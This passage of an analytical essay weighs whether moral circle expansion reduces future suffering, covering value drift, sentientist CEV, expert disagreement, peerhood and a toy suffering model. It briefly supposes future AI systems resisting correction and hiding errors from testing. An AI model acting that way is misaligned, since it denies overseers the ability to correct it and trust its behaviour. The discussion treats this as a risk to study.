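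Laws and outside pressure can make a change last longer. Forethought gives the example of the Mormon Church, which endorsed polygamy until the US government put it under intense pressure to stop. In 1890 the church's president announced a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. People who at first only conform to a new rule, or their children, may come to believe in it. A law protecting digital minds could therefore strengthen the attitudes behind it.

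Forethought suggests that liberal and egalitarian values may have spread partly because societies that held them did better economically. If so, the trend may not continue once AI makes human labour worthless. Advocates who expect the moral circle to keep growing because it has grown for two centuries would then be relying on conditions that AI might remove.

### Selection against concern for suffering

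Drift could also have a direction. Some longtermists worry that competition to settle space will favour civilisations that care little about suffering.

Two groups might both want to fill the galaxy with happiness, but only the first also cares about avoiding suffering. Before expanding, the first group has to check that its settlements won't create miserable minds, and it has more to lose if someone corrupts its values. If expanding as fast as possible would cause one unit of suffering for every ten units of happiness, the first group has a reason to slow down and reduce the suffering. The second group has no such reason, so it may take most of the territory. The same could happen within a civilisation if people who want to expand quickly push out colleagues who urge caution.

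If the first group expanded now and dealt with suffering later, it could not prevent the suffering that would occur during the expansion, for instance in wars with rivals or in sentient programs that control the spacecraft.

Nobody knows how strong this selection would be. If caution made each doubling of the first group's territory take 1% longer, the second group would be only about twice as large after 100 doublings of its own. If each doubling took 10% longer, the second group would be more than 500 times as large. But territory could not keep doubling at a steady pace for long, because nothing travels faster than light, so the final gap might be much smaller.

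This competition would select against concern for suffering, but a wide moral circle could survive it. A civilisation that wanted to create as many happy digital minds as possible, and didn't worry about the unhappy ones, would have a wide circle and a strong motive to expand. Selection could therefore preserve the kind of MCE that Vinding warns about, without the concern for suffering that he wants to add.

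Selection needs continuing competition, so a single power that controlled the future and protected its own goals could stop selection. Anthis quotes Tomasik as saying that today's values will "very likely" be lost to entropy or Darwinian forces, but that there is some chance of a lasting lock-in. The long-term case for spreading values relies heavily on that chance. Another response is to develop safeguards that require so few resources that even civilisations with little concern for suffering would use them.

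### Writing nonhuman interests into an AI's goals

A more direct approach is to make an AI consider all sentient beings whether or not most humans do. Moret's *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* proposes changing CEV to do this. Standard CEV works out what humans alive today would want after ideal reflection, so it would protect a pig or a digital mind only to the extent that those humans would then care about it. Moret's alternative, Sentientist Coherent Extrapolated Volition, would include the interests of all sentient beings directly.

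Moret argues that developers can't leave it to the AI to decide whose views or interests count (standing), how to identify them (measurement) and how to combine them (aggregation). Standard coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) already settles standing by including only humans.

To show why this is troubling, Moret imagines a version of CEV that includes only men, and another that includes only the chief executive of the company that builds the AI. After enough reflection, the chief executive might care about everyone equally, but most people would still reject the plan because that might not happen. Moret thinks this risk is greater for animals and digital minds, since people tend to care more about those who are similar and close to them. Humans have also caused animals immense suffering for the sake of taste, and nobody would trust the company's plan if its chief executive had a comparable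 record of torturing other people.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has defended the human-centred approach. According to Moret, he argues that human preferences already include animals' well-being, and that an AI would act on those preferences with more foresight than people do. He also thinks it would be hard to justify building an AI that cares more about animals than humans do. His approach gives MCE a clear role, because an AI that serves human preferences will treat animals better if humans care more about them. But a campaign would have to be very large. If the AI gave equal weight to all 8 billion people now alive, persuading 10 million would change the views of only about one person in 800.

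Moret argues that standard CEV could lead to s-risks, for example through suffering subprograms or simulated minds. Badly cleaned spacecraft might also carry microbes to other planets, where animals could eventually evolve. If the AI gave weight to these victims' own interests, it would have a reason to prevent these outcomes even if most humans didn't care.

The proposal has its own problems. An AI can ask people what they want and observe what they choose, but it is unclear what a hen would want if it knew more and thought faster. Combining interests is also difficult. If every being counted equally, the interests of insects would vastly outweigh those of humans because there are so many more insects, and a digital mind could gain influence by copying itself. Few developers are likely to accept an AI that might put mosquitoes' interests first. Including more beings also increases the number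 that a near miss could harm. Moret says only that there are very strong reasons to include all sentient beings if developers can, and that other considerations could outweigh those reasons in practice.

Somebody still has to convince developers to take the direct route, but that means persuading far fewer people than a campaign to change humanity's values would. The result would also depend less on what people decide after long reflection.

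Developers face a smaller version of the same choice when they train today's AI systems on human ratings. A system trained only this way learns to consider animals as much as raters reward it for doing so. A company could change this by rewriting the raters' instructions, without changing anyone's moral circle. It would then need to check whether the system's concern extended beyond its training cases. The reversed reward model in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* suggests that narrow training can have broad effects. Concern for hens may not spread as easily, and later training could weaken it.

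### Slow campaigns and fast AI progress

AI advanced so fast in 2026 that donors should take seriously the possibility of value lock-in within years. Early lock-in would make drift less of a worry, because a campaign's effects would have little time to fade, but it would also give the campaign little time to work. A campaign that needs 30 years of steady progress to win over 10% of the population will have won over only about 3% after ten years.

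Anthis argued in 2018 that the sooner advanced AI arrives, the more urgent both MCE and alignment become. He added that if there were too little time to solve alignment, MCE might still have a partial effect on how AI turned out. Lewis's argument makes this second point doubtful. If developers cannot control an AI's goals, their concern for animals will mostly not affect those goals. MCE could still help if developers had partial control, for example if they could stop the AI from running certain kinds of simulation but not choose its final goal.

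AI could advance quickly without locking in values early. As long as companies keep replacing and retraining their systems, each new version gives people another chance to change how it treats animals and digital minds. Those chances end when a system becomes powerful enough to resist correction, or when its owners can stop anyone else from changing it. Slow cultural advocacy is most useful if that point is decades away or never comes. If it is only a few years away, slow advocacy will mostly come too late, and a developer's decision about whose interests an AI should consider could matter more than a national campaign.

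## Finding what each disagreement rests on

People who disagree about MCE may be answering different questions, hold different moral values, make different factual forecasts, or have different intuitions about the same evidence. More research could settle some of these disputes but not others. Evidence about how long new attitudes last might change the minds of Lewis or Anthis, but not of someone who thinks no amount of happiness can make up for torture.

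### Sorting the disagreements

A reader can start by checking whether both people have the same work, outcome and alternative in mind. One of Question Mark's arguments in *Why I'm skeptical of moral circle expansion as a cause area* is that a wide moral circle distresses the people who have one. On this view, most of the suffering after a mass shooting is experienced by the many people who feel bad for the victims, and a society of psychopaths might suffer less per person despite having more crime. Question Mark accepts that this may matter less to longtermists. Someone who worries about s-risks can set the argument aside without refuting it, because it is about a different outcome.

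If two people are answering the same question, any disagreement that would remain if they agreed on everything that will happen is about values. Little of the dispute over the sign claim is of this kind. Vinding and a classical utilitarian might judge a future with more happiness and more suffering very differently, but they would agree that suffering had increased. Values directly affect the sign claim only through whose suffering counts and how someone compares a few cases of agony with a great many mild pains.

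One can identify a factual forecast by asking what observation would change each person's mind. Question Mark doubts that wide moral circles can last, and cites a computer simulation in which ethnocentric groups tended to outcompete selfish, universalist and traitorous ones. A commenter replied that real societies are far more complex than the simulation, and that some forces push them towards cooperation. Historians could help by checking whether more inclusive societies have tended to grow or shrink. Forethought suggests that liberal societies spread partly because they did better economically, which conflicts with the simulation's result, at least for the past two centuries.

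Sometimes two people know the same facts and still disagree, as Anthis and one commenter did. Anthis guesses that a given amount of energy, say 100 joules, could produce suffering that is far worse than the best happiness it could produce is good. His evidence includes wild animals, which seem to suffer more than they enjoy. The commenter thought the natural starting assumption was that the two would be equal, and considered two evolutionary reasons why they might not be. Dying may hurt an animal's genetic success more than any single success helps it, and an animal stuck in bliss might forget to eat. The commenter doubted the first reason because many animals risk death for a chance to mate, and found the second stronger but not entirely satisfying because it depends heavily on how one defines an animal's states.

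Anthis's post contains many disputes like this. He lists eleven considerations about how good the far future will be, ordered roughly by how strongly he expects to disagree with optimists. At least six are forecasts, such as whether efficient technology will make sentient labour unnecessary. But he found so little data or solid theory on them that his disagreements "have mostly just come down to differences in intuition". He thinks studying how societies and technologies have changed could improve these intuitions, so people may eventually be able to test some of the forecasts.

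### Tomasik and Yudkowsky on which beings count

Tomasik and Yudkowsky hold almost opposite views on how many beings matter. They disagree partly about facts, not only about values, even though they seem to share a metaphysics of consciousness.

*I Really Don't Understand Eliezer Yudkowsky's Position on Consciousness* quotes Yudkowsky as saying that chickens and GPT-3, an early large language model, are both "unsentient". He holds that even a very simple learning process can feel like something, provided it runs on top of a mind that reflects on and models itself. Tomasik instead lets a being's features add to its moral weight by degrees. If neuroscientists proved that chickens have the self-model Yudkowsky requires, he would have a reason to include them. If they proved the opposite, Tomasik could still give chickens some weight for their other features. The disagreement therefore rests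 partly on whether a being must model itself in order to matter, which brain scans can't settle even if they show whether chickens do.

Tomasik has a similar disagreement with Luke Muehlhauser, who was asked and investigated for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy which beings deserve moral concern. In *2017 Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood*, Muehlhauser (2017) found little agreement on which animals qualify, although many experts agree that some do, and he relied heavily on his own intuitions. According to notes of a conversation between the two, published by Open Philanthropy (2016), a core disagreement is that Muehlhauser thinks a process must cross a threshold before it has any moral weight, and Tomasik does not.

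Tomasik and Muehlhauser also draw different moral conclusions from illusionism, the view that consciousness only seems to have a special inner nature that science cannot explain. In an essay quoted in *Quick general thoughts on suffering and consciousness*, Tomasik says he understands the intuition that pain doesn't matter if nobody notices it. But he thinks illusionism undermines that intuition, because the difference between conscious and unconscious pain is partly a trick of the brain. Muehlhauser does not think illusionism has such large moral implications. A commenter in the same discussion compared people who care only about human-like consciousness to someone who loves piston steam engines but has little interest in other engines. Learning more about engines would not settle how far that person's interest ought to extend.

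A new theory of consciousness could change someone's moral principles instead of their moral circle. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, a review essay, gives the example of panpsychism, the view that everything is conscious. Someone who accepted it could include rocks in their moral circle, or could decide that consciousness is not enough for moral status.

This limits what consciousness research can do for MCE. One commenter on Anthis's post expected a mature science of consciousness to widen people's moral circles significantly. Tomasik agreed that understanding minds better would generally help, but cited Yudkowsky and the philosopher Daniel Dennett as evidence that it does not guarantee wider moral circles. If he is right, advocates can do more than wait for neuroscience, but they will have to change moral judgements as well as supply facts.

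### The main cruxes

A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's verdict. The table lists the main cruxes. For some of them, a better argument would be more useful than new empirical evidence.

| Crux | Who stands where | Kind of disagreement | What could move them |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the alternative to MCE? | Anthis compares it with alignment, Vinding with suffering-focused values, DiGiovanni with targeted work | Different questions | Asking all three to rank the same options |
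| Would people with wide circles create many more beings? | Vinding and Question Mark worry that they would; Anthis and Paez worry more about beings whom nobody cares about | Forecast | Surveys of people who already care about digital minds |
| Would powerful beings exploit weaker minds without advocacy? | Anthis thinks it likely; Christiano is optimistic about reflection | Forecast, with much intuition | How firms treat AI systems as evidence of sentience grows; research on whether reward motivates as well as punishment |
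| Does concern for animals spread to digital minds? | Anthis and Paez suggest it may; Faville is cautious | Forecast | Experiments that follow people for months after a campaign |
| How often would AI designers' moral circles decide the outcome? | Lewis says rarely; Anthis adds futures in which AI develops slowly | Forecast | Records of how developers choose whose interests a system considers |
| How likely and how bad are near misses? | Tomasik worries about them; Gloor thinks most would be no worse than an AI with unrelated goals | Forecast, with much intuition | How often testing catches reversed or distorted goals |
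| Which beings count? | Tomasik includes very many, Yudkowsky few | Values and intuition, partly factual | Evidence about self-models, for Yudkowsky |
| How much should robustness matter? | DiGiovanni gives it great weight, Anthis little | Values, about how to act under uncertainty | Arguments about decision-making; the record of projects that once looked safe |

A crux for one researcher may be irrelevant to another. An experiment showing that concern spreads easily from hens to software would strengthen Anthis and Paez's case, but it would hardly affect the view of Lewis, who doubts that designers' attitudes often decide the outcome. It might even worry Vinding if the participants also wanted to create more sentient software. Before paying for such a study, a funder should ask which researchers would change their minds, and in which direction.

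Researchers could make progress within a few years on whether concern spreads, what people with wide moral circles want, and how developers choose. Near misses are harder to study, because tests on today's systems reveal little about errors that a far more powerful system might hide or protect from correction.

### Why population ethics matters to someone who counts only suffering

Population ethics is the part of moral philosophy that covers when it is good or bad to bring beings into existence. It matters even to a donor who only wants less suffering and gives no credit for extra happy lives, because other people's views on it will help determine how many beings exist.

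Suppose two societies care equally about the digital minds that exist. Most people in the first think every additional happy mind makes the world better. Most people in the second accept what philosophers call the asymmetry, the view that it is wrong to create a miserable being but there is no corresponding duty to create a happy one. The second society might be content with very few digital minds, while the first might create a trillion times as many.

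Anthis notes that philosophers dispute whether creating happy beings is a good thing comparable to helping those who already exist. At least one commenter on his post, who cares about very small and strange minds, thought it was, and reached a conclusion much like the one Vinding fears. If small minds matter as much as large ones, the commenter argued, the greatest danger is that people will waste resources on large minds instead of creating as many small, happy ones as possible. The commenter treated suffering as the lesser concern, estimating that losing even 10% of that happiness would be worse than all the incidental suffering of worker minds.

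One forum comment can't show how common this view is. Researchers could survey people who care about digital minds, asking whether they would create more of them and how much suffering they would accept as a side effect. But the answers would reflect what people want today, which might change if technology made happy minds easy to create.

Two donors with identical values, both counting only suffering, could therefore still disagree about whether MCE does more good than harm. One might expect most future people to want large populations, while the other expects them to accept the asymmetry. The donors may argue about ethics even though they disagree about which ethical views other people will hold.

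### A small model of the sign

A simple model, made up here as an illustration, shows how the main forecasts combine. Let MCE change three things:

- It raises the number of beings by a share *g*.
- It cuts the average suffering per being by a share *r*.
- It adds a probability *m* of a near miss that is *K* times as bad as all the suffering that would otherwise occur.

If suffering without MCE equals 1, expected suffering with MCE is

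(1 + *g*)(1 − *r*) + *mK*.

A result below 1 means MCE reduces expected suffering. Without near misses, MCE breaks even when *r* = *g*/(1 + *g*). To keep total suffering constant, suffering per being has to fall by about 17% if the population grows by 20%, by 50% if it doubles, and by 90% if it grows tenfold.

The next table shows two sets of invented inputs, neither of which is obviously unreasonable.

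| | *g* | *r* | *m* | *K* | Expected suffering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable case | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.0001 | 100 | 0.61 |
| Unfavourable case | 1 | 0.4 | 0.001 | 100 | 1.30 |

MCE cuts expected suffering by 39% in the favourable case and adds 30% in the unfavourable case. Population growth affects the result most. Changing only *g* in the favourable case, from 0.2 to 1, raises the result from 0.61 to 1.01, so MCE then slightly increases expected suffering. Changing only *r* to 0.4 raises it to 0.73, and changing only *m* to 0.001 raises it to 0.70. The benefit from *r* is also limited, because suffering per being can't fall by more than 100%, while the population could grow a millionfold.

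This ranking depends on *K* being only 100. At that value, the chance of a near miss would have to reach one in 250 to cancel the benefit in the favourable case. If a near miss were a million times as bad as the baseline, as in Tomasik's rough calculation about a reversed AI goal, a chance of one in 2.5 million would be enough. Someone who takes such extreme outcomes seriously should spend more time on *m* and *K* than on population growth, even though those two inputs have the least evidence behind them.

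Question Mark suggests that antinatalists, who think it wrong to bring beings into existence, may want to narrow moral circles. To justify this under the model, leaving near misses aside, they would need to expect wider concern to add enough beings to outweigh the reduction in each being's suffering, for example by doubling the population while cutting suffering per being by less than half. Opposing the creation of new beings does not by itself make that forecast more likely to be true.

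The model also assumes that advocacy succeeds. If today's campaigns had only a 1% chance of changing the values of those in power, and otherwise had no effect, expected suffering would be 0.996 in the favourable case and 1.003 in the unfavourable one. The effect would keep the same sign in each case but be a hundred times smaller. However, a backlash that narrowed moral circles could reverse the effect.

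The model also has no term for threats or spite, and it treats a million headaches as equivalent to some amount of torture. It lets a person choose *g* and *r* separately, although people who value digital minds enough to create more of them may take more care over how those minds feel. It can't rank MCE against other work because it includes no alternatives.

### Anthis's lists of biases

When the evidence is this thin, temperament may influence which numbers seem reasonable. Anthis lists 16 factors that might bias someone towards AI alignment and 17 that might bias someone towards MCE. Most of them come in pairs, such as these:

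| Possible bias towards AI alignment | Possible bias towards MCE |
|---|---|
| Having no personal connections to animals, such as childhood pets | Having such connections |
| Dreaming of being the hero of a science fiction story | Dreaming of leading a social movement |
| Preferring technical research | Preferring social projects |
| Thinking of activists as irrational | Thinking of activists as the true leaders of history |
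| Being generally happy | Being generally unhappy |
| Having little experience of extreme suffering | Having a lot of it |

A few reasons have no counterpart on the other side. For example, people may favour MCE because they dismiss AI risk as nonsense when they first hear of it, or because they want to see direct results from their work.

Anthis was wary of raising the subject of bias. He warned that such discussions easily become personal attacks, and that people can usually answer one accusation with another about as strong. He also said that fitting a list doesn't make someone wrong, and that the views of friends or community leaders can be real evidence. He included the lists because he thought people's views on the topic depended more on judgement calls than on facts. He thought someone could read his whole post and lean towards alignment on every point without giving a critic much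 to object to.

One commenter objected that the section on alignment made assumptions about the people who work on it. When another reader asked whether there was a better way to discuss biases, the commenter replied by asking how to define a bias and what standard to judge it against. This is a serious problem for the lists, because no one can use a list of traits to tell a bias from relevant experience without already knowing the right answer. Growing up with a dog, for example, might make a person sentimental about animals, but it might also teach that person something true about what animals feel. The same goes for having suffered severely.

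The lists also make it easy to dismiss opponents' views as biased. An alignment researcher can attribute support for MCE to unhappiness and a liking for activists, and an MCE supporter can attribute support for alignment to a desire to save the world by being clever. Neither explanation shows whether future people would exploit digital minds. Because the lists are nearly symmetrical, they favour one side only if the biases towards the other are stronger. Anthis thought the biases towards alignment were quite a bit stronger among effective altruists, but this is also a judgement call, and it supports his conclusion. Neither list includes having a job or an organisation that depends on the answer, though Anthis had co-founded an organisation committed to MCE.

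The lists are more useful when readers apply them to themselves. A donor who recognizes many of their own traits in the MCE column could rerun the model with a critic's estimate of population growth and see whether the sign of the result changes. A donor who fits the alignment column could try a higher figure for how much concern improves lives. Readers can also test some of their leanings, for instance by guessing how many past campaigns or technical projects met their stated goals and then looking up the results. Consistently overestimating the success of campaigns would be evidence of bias, regardless of who is right about MCE.

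## Judging who counts as a peer and how independent the views are

A donor who can't settle these forecasts alone may want to rely on the researchers' verdicts. How much weight the verdicts deserve depends on how good each researcher is at this kind of question and whether they reached their views independently. Seven people leaning towards the view that MCE lowers suffering would be much stronger evidence if they had worked in isolation than if they had all picked it up from the same few essays.

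### What makes someone a peer

An epistemic peer is someone about as well placed as you to answer a question. King (2012), in *Disagreement*, quotes a common definition in which peers are equally familiar with the evidence and arguments and equal in virtues such as intelligence, thoughtfulness and freedom from bias. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, considers only the likelihood of error, so you count a friend as a peer on a claim if you think the two of you would be equally likely to be mistaken if you disagreed about it.

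Two people can be peers under one of these definitions but not another. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett imagines two maths students who might score equally well, although one solves the problems properly and the other regularly makes two errors that cancel out. A donor cares about accuracy, but nobody can yet check how accurate anyone's views about the far future are, so the donor has to go by evidence and ability.

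King lists four conditions for a disagreement between acknowledged peers. The two people must disagree about the same claim, have the same evidence, be equally good at responding to it, and have good reason to think the other three conditions hold. He argues that people rarely meet all four on complicated questions. Anthis, Vinding and DiGiovanni don't meet the first condition on how much priority MCE should get, because they compared it with different alternatives.

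Sharing all the same evidence is harder than it seems. King describes two philosophers who read the same books, attend the same conferences and spend the same number of hours thinking about free will. Few people go to such trouble, and even these two might have different intuitions, which neither can give the other by describing them. That is a serious obstacle here, since Anthis calls his own views mostly intuitions. Baumann also invited readers to contact him about his unpublished doubts over whether advocacy is robust, so anyone who did may know something the others don't. A single unshared item can be enough to keep two people from being peers. In King's example, two detectives share every clue except the one that proves the defendant guilty.

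Equal ability is easier to imagine, because different strengths can balance. A researcher who studies animal campaigns and one who studies bargaining between AI systems might be equally reliable about MCE overall. But a donor can't tell whether their strengths balance without knowing which part of the problem matters most, and the researchers disagree about that. Martin (2020), in *What does determining that a disagreement is not a 'peer disagreement' mean?*, argues that you can assess an opponent's competence only if you both agree on what knowing the answer would require. Anthis worries that effective altruists rely too much on armchair research, partly because it is easier than studying historical texts and makes the thinker look clever. Someone who considers careful argument the best guide to the far future would rank the same researchers differently than Anthis would.

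The simplest evidence of skill would be a track record, and Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, explains how even a layperson could use one. Today only specialists can say whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will know. Forecasts about MCE can't be checked this way. If sentient software exists and suffers in 2130, people still won't be able to observe how much it would have suffered without today's campaigns.

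A donor could instead check a researcher's forecasts about the next few years, such as whether a given AI company will adopt a policy on the welfare of its systems. A good record would show that the researcher is careful and knows the limits of their knowledge. It would be weaker evidence that they can predict events centuries away, where different causes may matter most.

Goldman also distinguishes knowing the answers in a field from knowing the debate, meaning the evidence, the arguments and what prominent people think of them. The MCE researchers plainly know the debate, but it is unknown whether any of them has unusually accurate beliefs about the far future.

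His other suggestion is to watch how experts handle each other's objections. If one expert always has a rebuttal and the other never does, that is some evidence that the first knows more, even for a listener who can't judge the rebuttals. By this test, the exchange over the 2018 post favours Lewis because Anthis added little in reply, but only slightly, since the post had already answered some of Lewis's points.

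### People who disagree about many linked questions

Elga describes Ann and Beth, two friends at opposite ends of politics who disagree about whether abortion is permissible. They have also discussed whether humans have souls, whether it is permissible to withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants, and whether rights are central to ethics. Ann thinks Beth got most of these wrong, so even setting aside her own reasoning about abortion, she expects Beth to be the mistaken one. By Elga's definition, Beth is therefore not Ann's peer on abortion, though she could be on a multiplication problem.

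Tomasik and Yudkowsky disagree about which beings matter. Each thinks the other is wrong about what consciousness requires, so neither has to treat the other as a peer on whether concern for very simple minds would do any good.

Most of the nine researchers are much closer in outlook. Anthis and Vinding both want moral concern for all sentient beings, take digital minds seriously and fear astronomical suffering. Elga says people who agree on much of their outlook may well count each other as peers, or near-peers, on the rest. So Anthis can't easily use their other differences to dismiss Vinding's warning about larger populations.

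One objection is that Ann takes her views on the linked questions for granted. Perhaps she should treat the whole cluster as a single disagreement, on which she has no independent reason to trust herself over Beth. Elga replies that if Ann set aside everything she believes about souls, rights and infants, she would lose so much of her outlook that she would have no definite opinion of Beth. This may explain why Ann doesn't have to defer to Beth, but it gives no reason to think Ann is right. It also doesn't help a donor who is new to the subject and has no settled views on the linked questions by which to judge anyone's reliability.

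Elga accepts that the people you count as peers will tend to agree with you already. A donor who chooses advisers for their good sense about animals, consciousness and population ethics will probably end up with people who share the donor's assumptions, and their agreement will feel like confirmation.

King warns that the rarity of true peers does not make disagreement harmless. It is usually unclear whose evidence or methods are better, and a person with no reason to prefer their own will struggle to justify ignoring a critic. A donor who says "Vinding isn't a peer of the researchers I trust" should be able to name something those researchers know or do better.

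### When another opinion adds nothing

Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A thousand such followers add no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion, even if the guru is highly reliable.

He makes the point precise with probabilities. Suppose X believes some claim, and you then learn that Y believes it too. Y's agreement should multiply your odds on the claim by this ratio:

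P(Y believes it, given that X does and it is true) ÷ P(Y believes it, given that X does and it is false)

If Y agrees with X 80% of the time whether or not X is right, the likelihood ratio is 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence. If Y would agree 80% of the time when X is right but only 40% of the time when X is wrong (invented figures), the ratio is 2 and your odds that X is right should double. So Y's agreement counts as extra evidence only if Y might have caught X's mistake, either by working separately or by reading X's reasons and looking hard for objections that X missed.

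*When experts disagree* (2006) objects that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that his proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. Barnett reports a related challenge from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, who argues that if a student copies a classmate's exam answer only after checking that the classmate is reliable, an observer can learn something about the classmate from the copied answer. That seems right, but it is consistent with the ratio, because a person who checks their sources is more likely to follow a good one. The challenge applies to anyone who dismisses every borrowed opinion without asking how the borrower chose it.

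People's views can also depend on each other even if they have never met. In Barnett's example, Dawn judges the sex of chickens by how they move their heads, while millions of other people judge it by how the birds strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies them. If Dawn says a chicken is female and the millions say it is male, the odds are about even, because the millions are all relying on the same sign. The same applies to researchers who infer the fate of digital minds from factory farming, because if the analogy is bad, it will mislead all of them.

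### Shared drafts, sources and money

Anthis thanks 20 people for feedback on the draft of his 2018 post, including Baumann, Tomasik, Vinding, Lewis and Michael Dickens, who made the only calculation Anthis knew of. In his 2017 post, Baumann thanks Tomasik, Lukas Gloor, David Althaus and Max Daniel. DiGiovanni thanks Baumann, Gloor and Althaus.

The worry that people will create more of the beings they value came from Tomasik. Vinding introduces it by quoting Tomasik, and DiGiovanni cites them both for it, so the three sources represent one discovery that two people later found convincing. Vinding added a calculation and concluded that MCE was still beneficial in expectation, and DiGiovanni considered the worry alongside the danger of a near miss. Because each did this further work, their agreement is some evidence for the worry, though less than if either had thought of it independently.

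Baumann observes that differences in values between communities such as effective altruism and the online forum LessWrong can often be traced to a few people. He names Tomasik and Peter Singer as people whose advocacy inspired many others. He meant this as evidence that advocacy works, but it is also a reason to suspect that many people in these communities care about wild animals or digital minds because of the same few writers.

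Reading each other's drafts gives the researchers more evidence in common, which makes them better peers but makes their agreement less independent. It also makes their remaining disagreements more informative. Lewis, for example, read Anthis's arguments before publication and still ranked MCE well below AI safety.

Lewis also gave the Sentience Institute $1,000 on the condition that the post be published. He decided on the gift before Anthis wrote the post, and Anthis edited the text after Lewis's feedback. Funding can bias conclusions. Goldman cites a study of reports on new cancer drugs in which 38% of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. But Lewis's gift did not depend on what the post concluded, and he went on to criticise the post. The gift is better evidence that few people are involved in this debate than that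 the post is biased.

Jobs and organisations are a larger concern. Anthis put MCE first and co-founded an institute that studies it. Vinding ranked promoting suffering-focused values above MCE alone, but below doing both, and co-founded a center that promotes those values. DiGiovanni leaned towards targeted work such as research on AI conflict, in a guide published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, which specialises in that research. The guide ends by suggesting donations to that center and to Vinding's. Their beliefs may have led them to these organisations, since people tend to found or join organisations they already agree with. Anthis says he chose MCE before the Sentience Institute existed. Even so, a ranking is harder to change once someone has built a career on it.

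### How many independent views are there?

A standard formula gives a rough answer. Treat each researcher's view as an estimate that contains some error, and let ρ be the average correlation between any two researchers' errors. If a single estimate has variance *v*, the average of *n* estimates has variance *v*[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]/*n*. As *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) explains, setting this equal to *v*/*n*ₑ gives the number of independent estimates that would be equally precise:

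*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

The nine researchers hold eight views if the co-authors Anthis and Paez count as one. With an assumed correlation of 0.6, the formula gives 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.6) = 8 / 5.2, or about 1.5 independent views. The table shows how much this number changes with the assumed correlation.

| Assumed correlation | Independent views among eight | Most that any number of views could be worth |
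|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | No limit |
| 0.2 | 3.3 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

The last column is the limit, 1/ρ. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) finds the same limit for combined expert probabilities. Clemen and Winkler's *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985) shows that a set of dependent sources is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones.

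Nobody can yet measure how correlated MCE researchers' errors are, because that requires questions with known answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) used such questions to test a panel of nine AI language models. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine amounted to about 2.2 independent judges, and the first five supplied 90% of that. On two of the three datasets, the best single model beat the whole panel. The researchers' errors could be more or less correlated than those of the models.

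The formula measures the precision of an average, not the chance that a majority is right. *The Phases of Hierarchy* gives an example in which everyone sometimes copies one common answer and otherwise judges independently. A larger group still helps when they judge independently, even though extra members add almost nothing under the formula. For MCE, this means ρ could differ from claim to claim. The researchers may have inherited the worry about larger populations from Tomasik but formed their own views on how hard it is to influence AI developers.

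Agreement alone doesn't prove dependence, either. Eight people who all give the right answer to a sum will agree perfectly without having copied.

With a correlation of 0.6, a ninth researcher from the same circle would raise the effective number of independent views by little more than 0.01. An equally reliable outsider whose errors were uncorrelated with theirs would raise it from 1.5 to 2.5, if the donor weighted the opinions properly.

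### Who never wrote

People who publish on MCE found the question worth their time. Someone who thinks nobody can predict the effects of moral attitudes centuries ahead has little reason to write about it, and someone who thinks MCE would achieve little will usually work on something else.

This could distort the record a great deal. Suppose 100 well-informed people have considered MCE, and half think it reduces expected suffering while half think its effect is impossible to predict. If 14% of the first group publish their view but only 2% of the second do, the public record will show seven supporters and one sceptic. (These numbers are invented.)

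Selection can also favor critics. Those who take up the subject may be more likely to publish than contented supporters, because arguing that a popular cause might backfire makes a more interesting essay than arguing that it is fine. But some doubts may stay private, as Baumann's did at first. It is hard to say which effect is larger, so a donor shouldn't assume that the majority who have said nothing publicly hold any particular view.

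Goldman warns that a bias shared by a whole field is the hardest for a layperson to detect, because the other experts they might consult have it too. Such a bias may come from a missing viewpoint, or from a habit of overstating results to attract funding. Nearly everyone on the MCE list belongs to or writes for the same movement. Strong altruism and an interest in philosophy, which Baumann considers rare, are probably common among them. Those traits may help people notice s-risks, but may also lead them to overestimate how much values, rather than profit or military rivalry, will shape the future.

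### Whose expertise is missing

Historians of social movements could say how often a campaign for one group changed attitudes to another, and how long the change lasted. The Sentience Institute has done a case study of the British antislavery movement, but it favours moral circle expansion and chose the case itself. A historian with no stake in the answer might pick movements that collapsed or provoked a lasting backlash.

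AI researchers outside the field could help assess near misses and Lewis's doubt about designers. Engineers who train large models know how often a reversed label or a badly specified goal gets through testing. People who write the rules for a model's behaviour know whether one colleague's concern for animals ever changes those rules.

Moral psychologists have supplied much of the evidence on whether concern spreads, but few have said what they think it implies for digital minds. They could also study what people with wide moral circles want, including whether they want more beings to exist.

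None of these specialists is a peer of the MCE researchers on the whole question, since most have never thought about s-risks. A donor could ask each about one step in the argument and combine the answers. The donor would be wise to ask before sending them the existing essays, because a historian who has just read Anthis or Vinding is no longer a fully independent source.

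## Working out how far the disagreement should move your confidence

Suppose a donor has read the arguments and is 85% confident that MCE lowers expected suffering. She asks three advisers she considers about as reliable as herself, and they answer 75%, 70% and 35%. (The figures are invented.) Conciliationists think she should move towards her advisers, while defenders of steadfast views think she may sometimes keep her original confidence. Depending on the rule she follows, she could end up at 66%, stay at 85% or rise to 96%.

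### Splitting the difference

The standard example, from Christensen's *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007), is a restaurant bill that five friends agree to split evenly after adding a 20% tip. Christensen imagines working out in his head that each person owes $43, while one of his friends gets $45. Over years of such dinners, she has been right as often as he has when they disagreed. Neither is tired, drunk or less sure than usual. Christensen thinks he should now give the two answers roughly equal credence.

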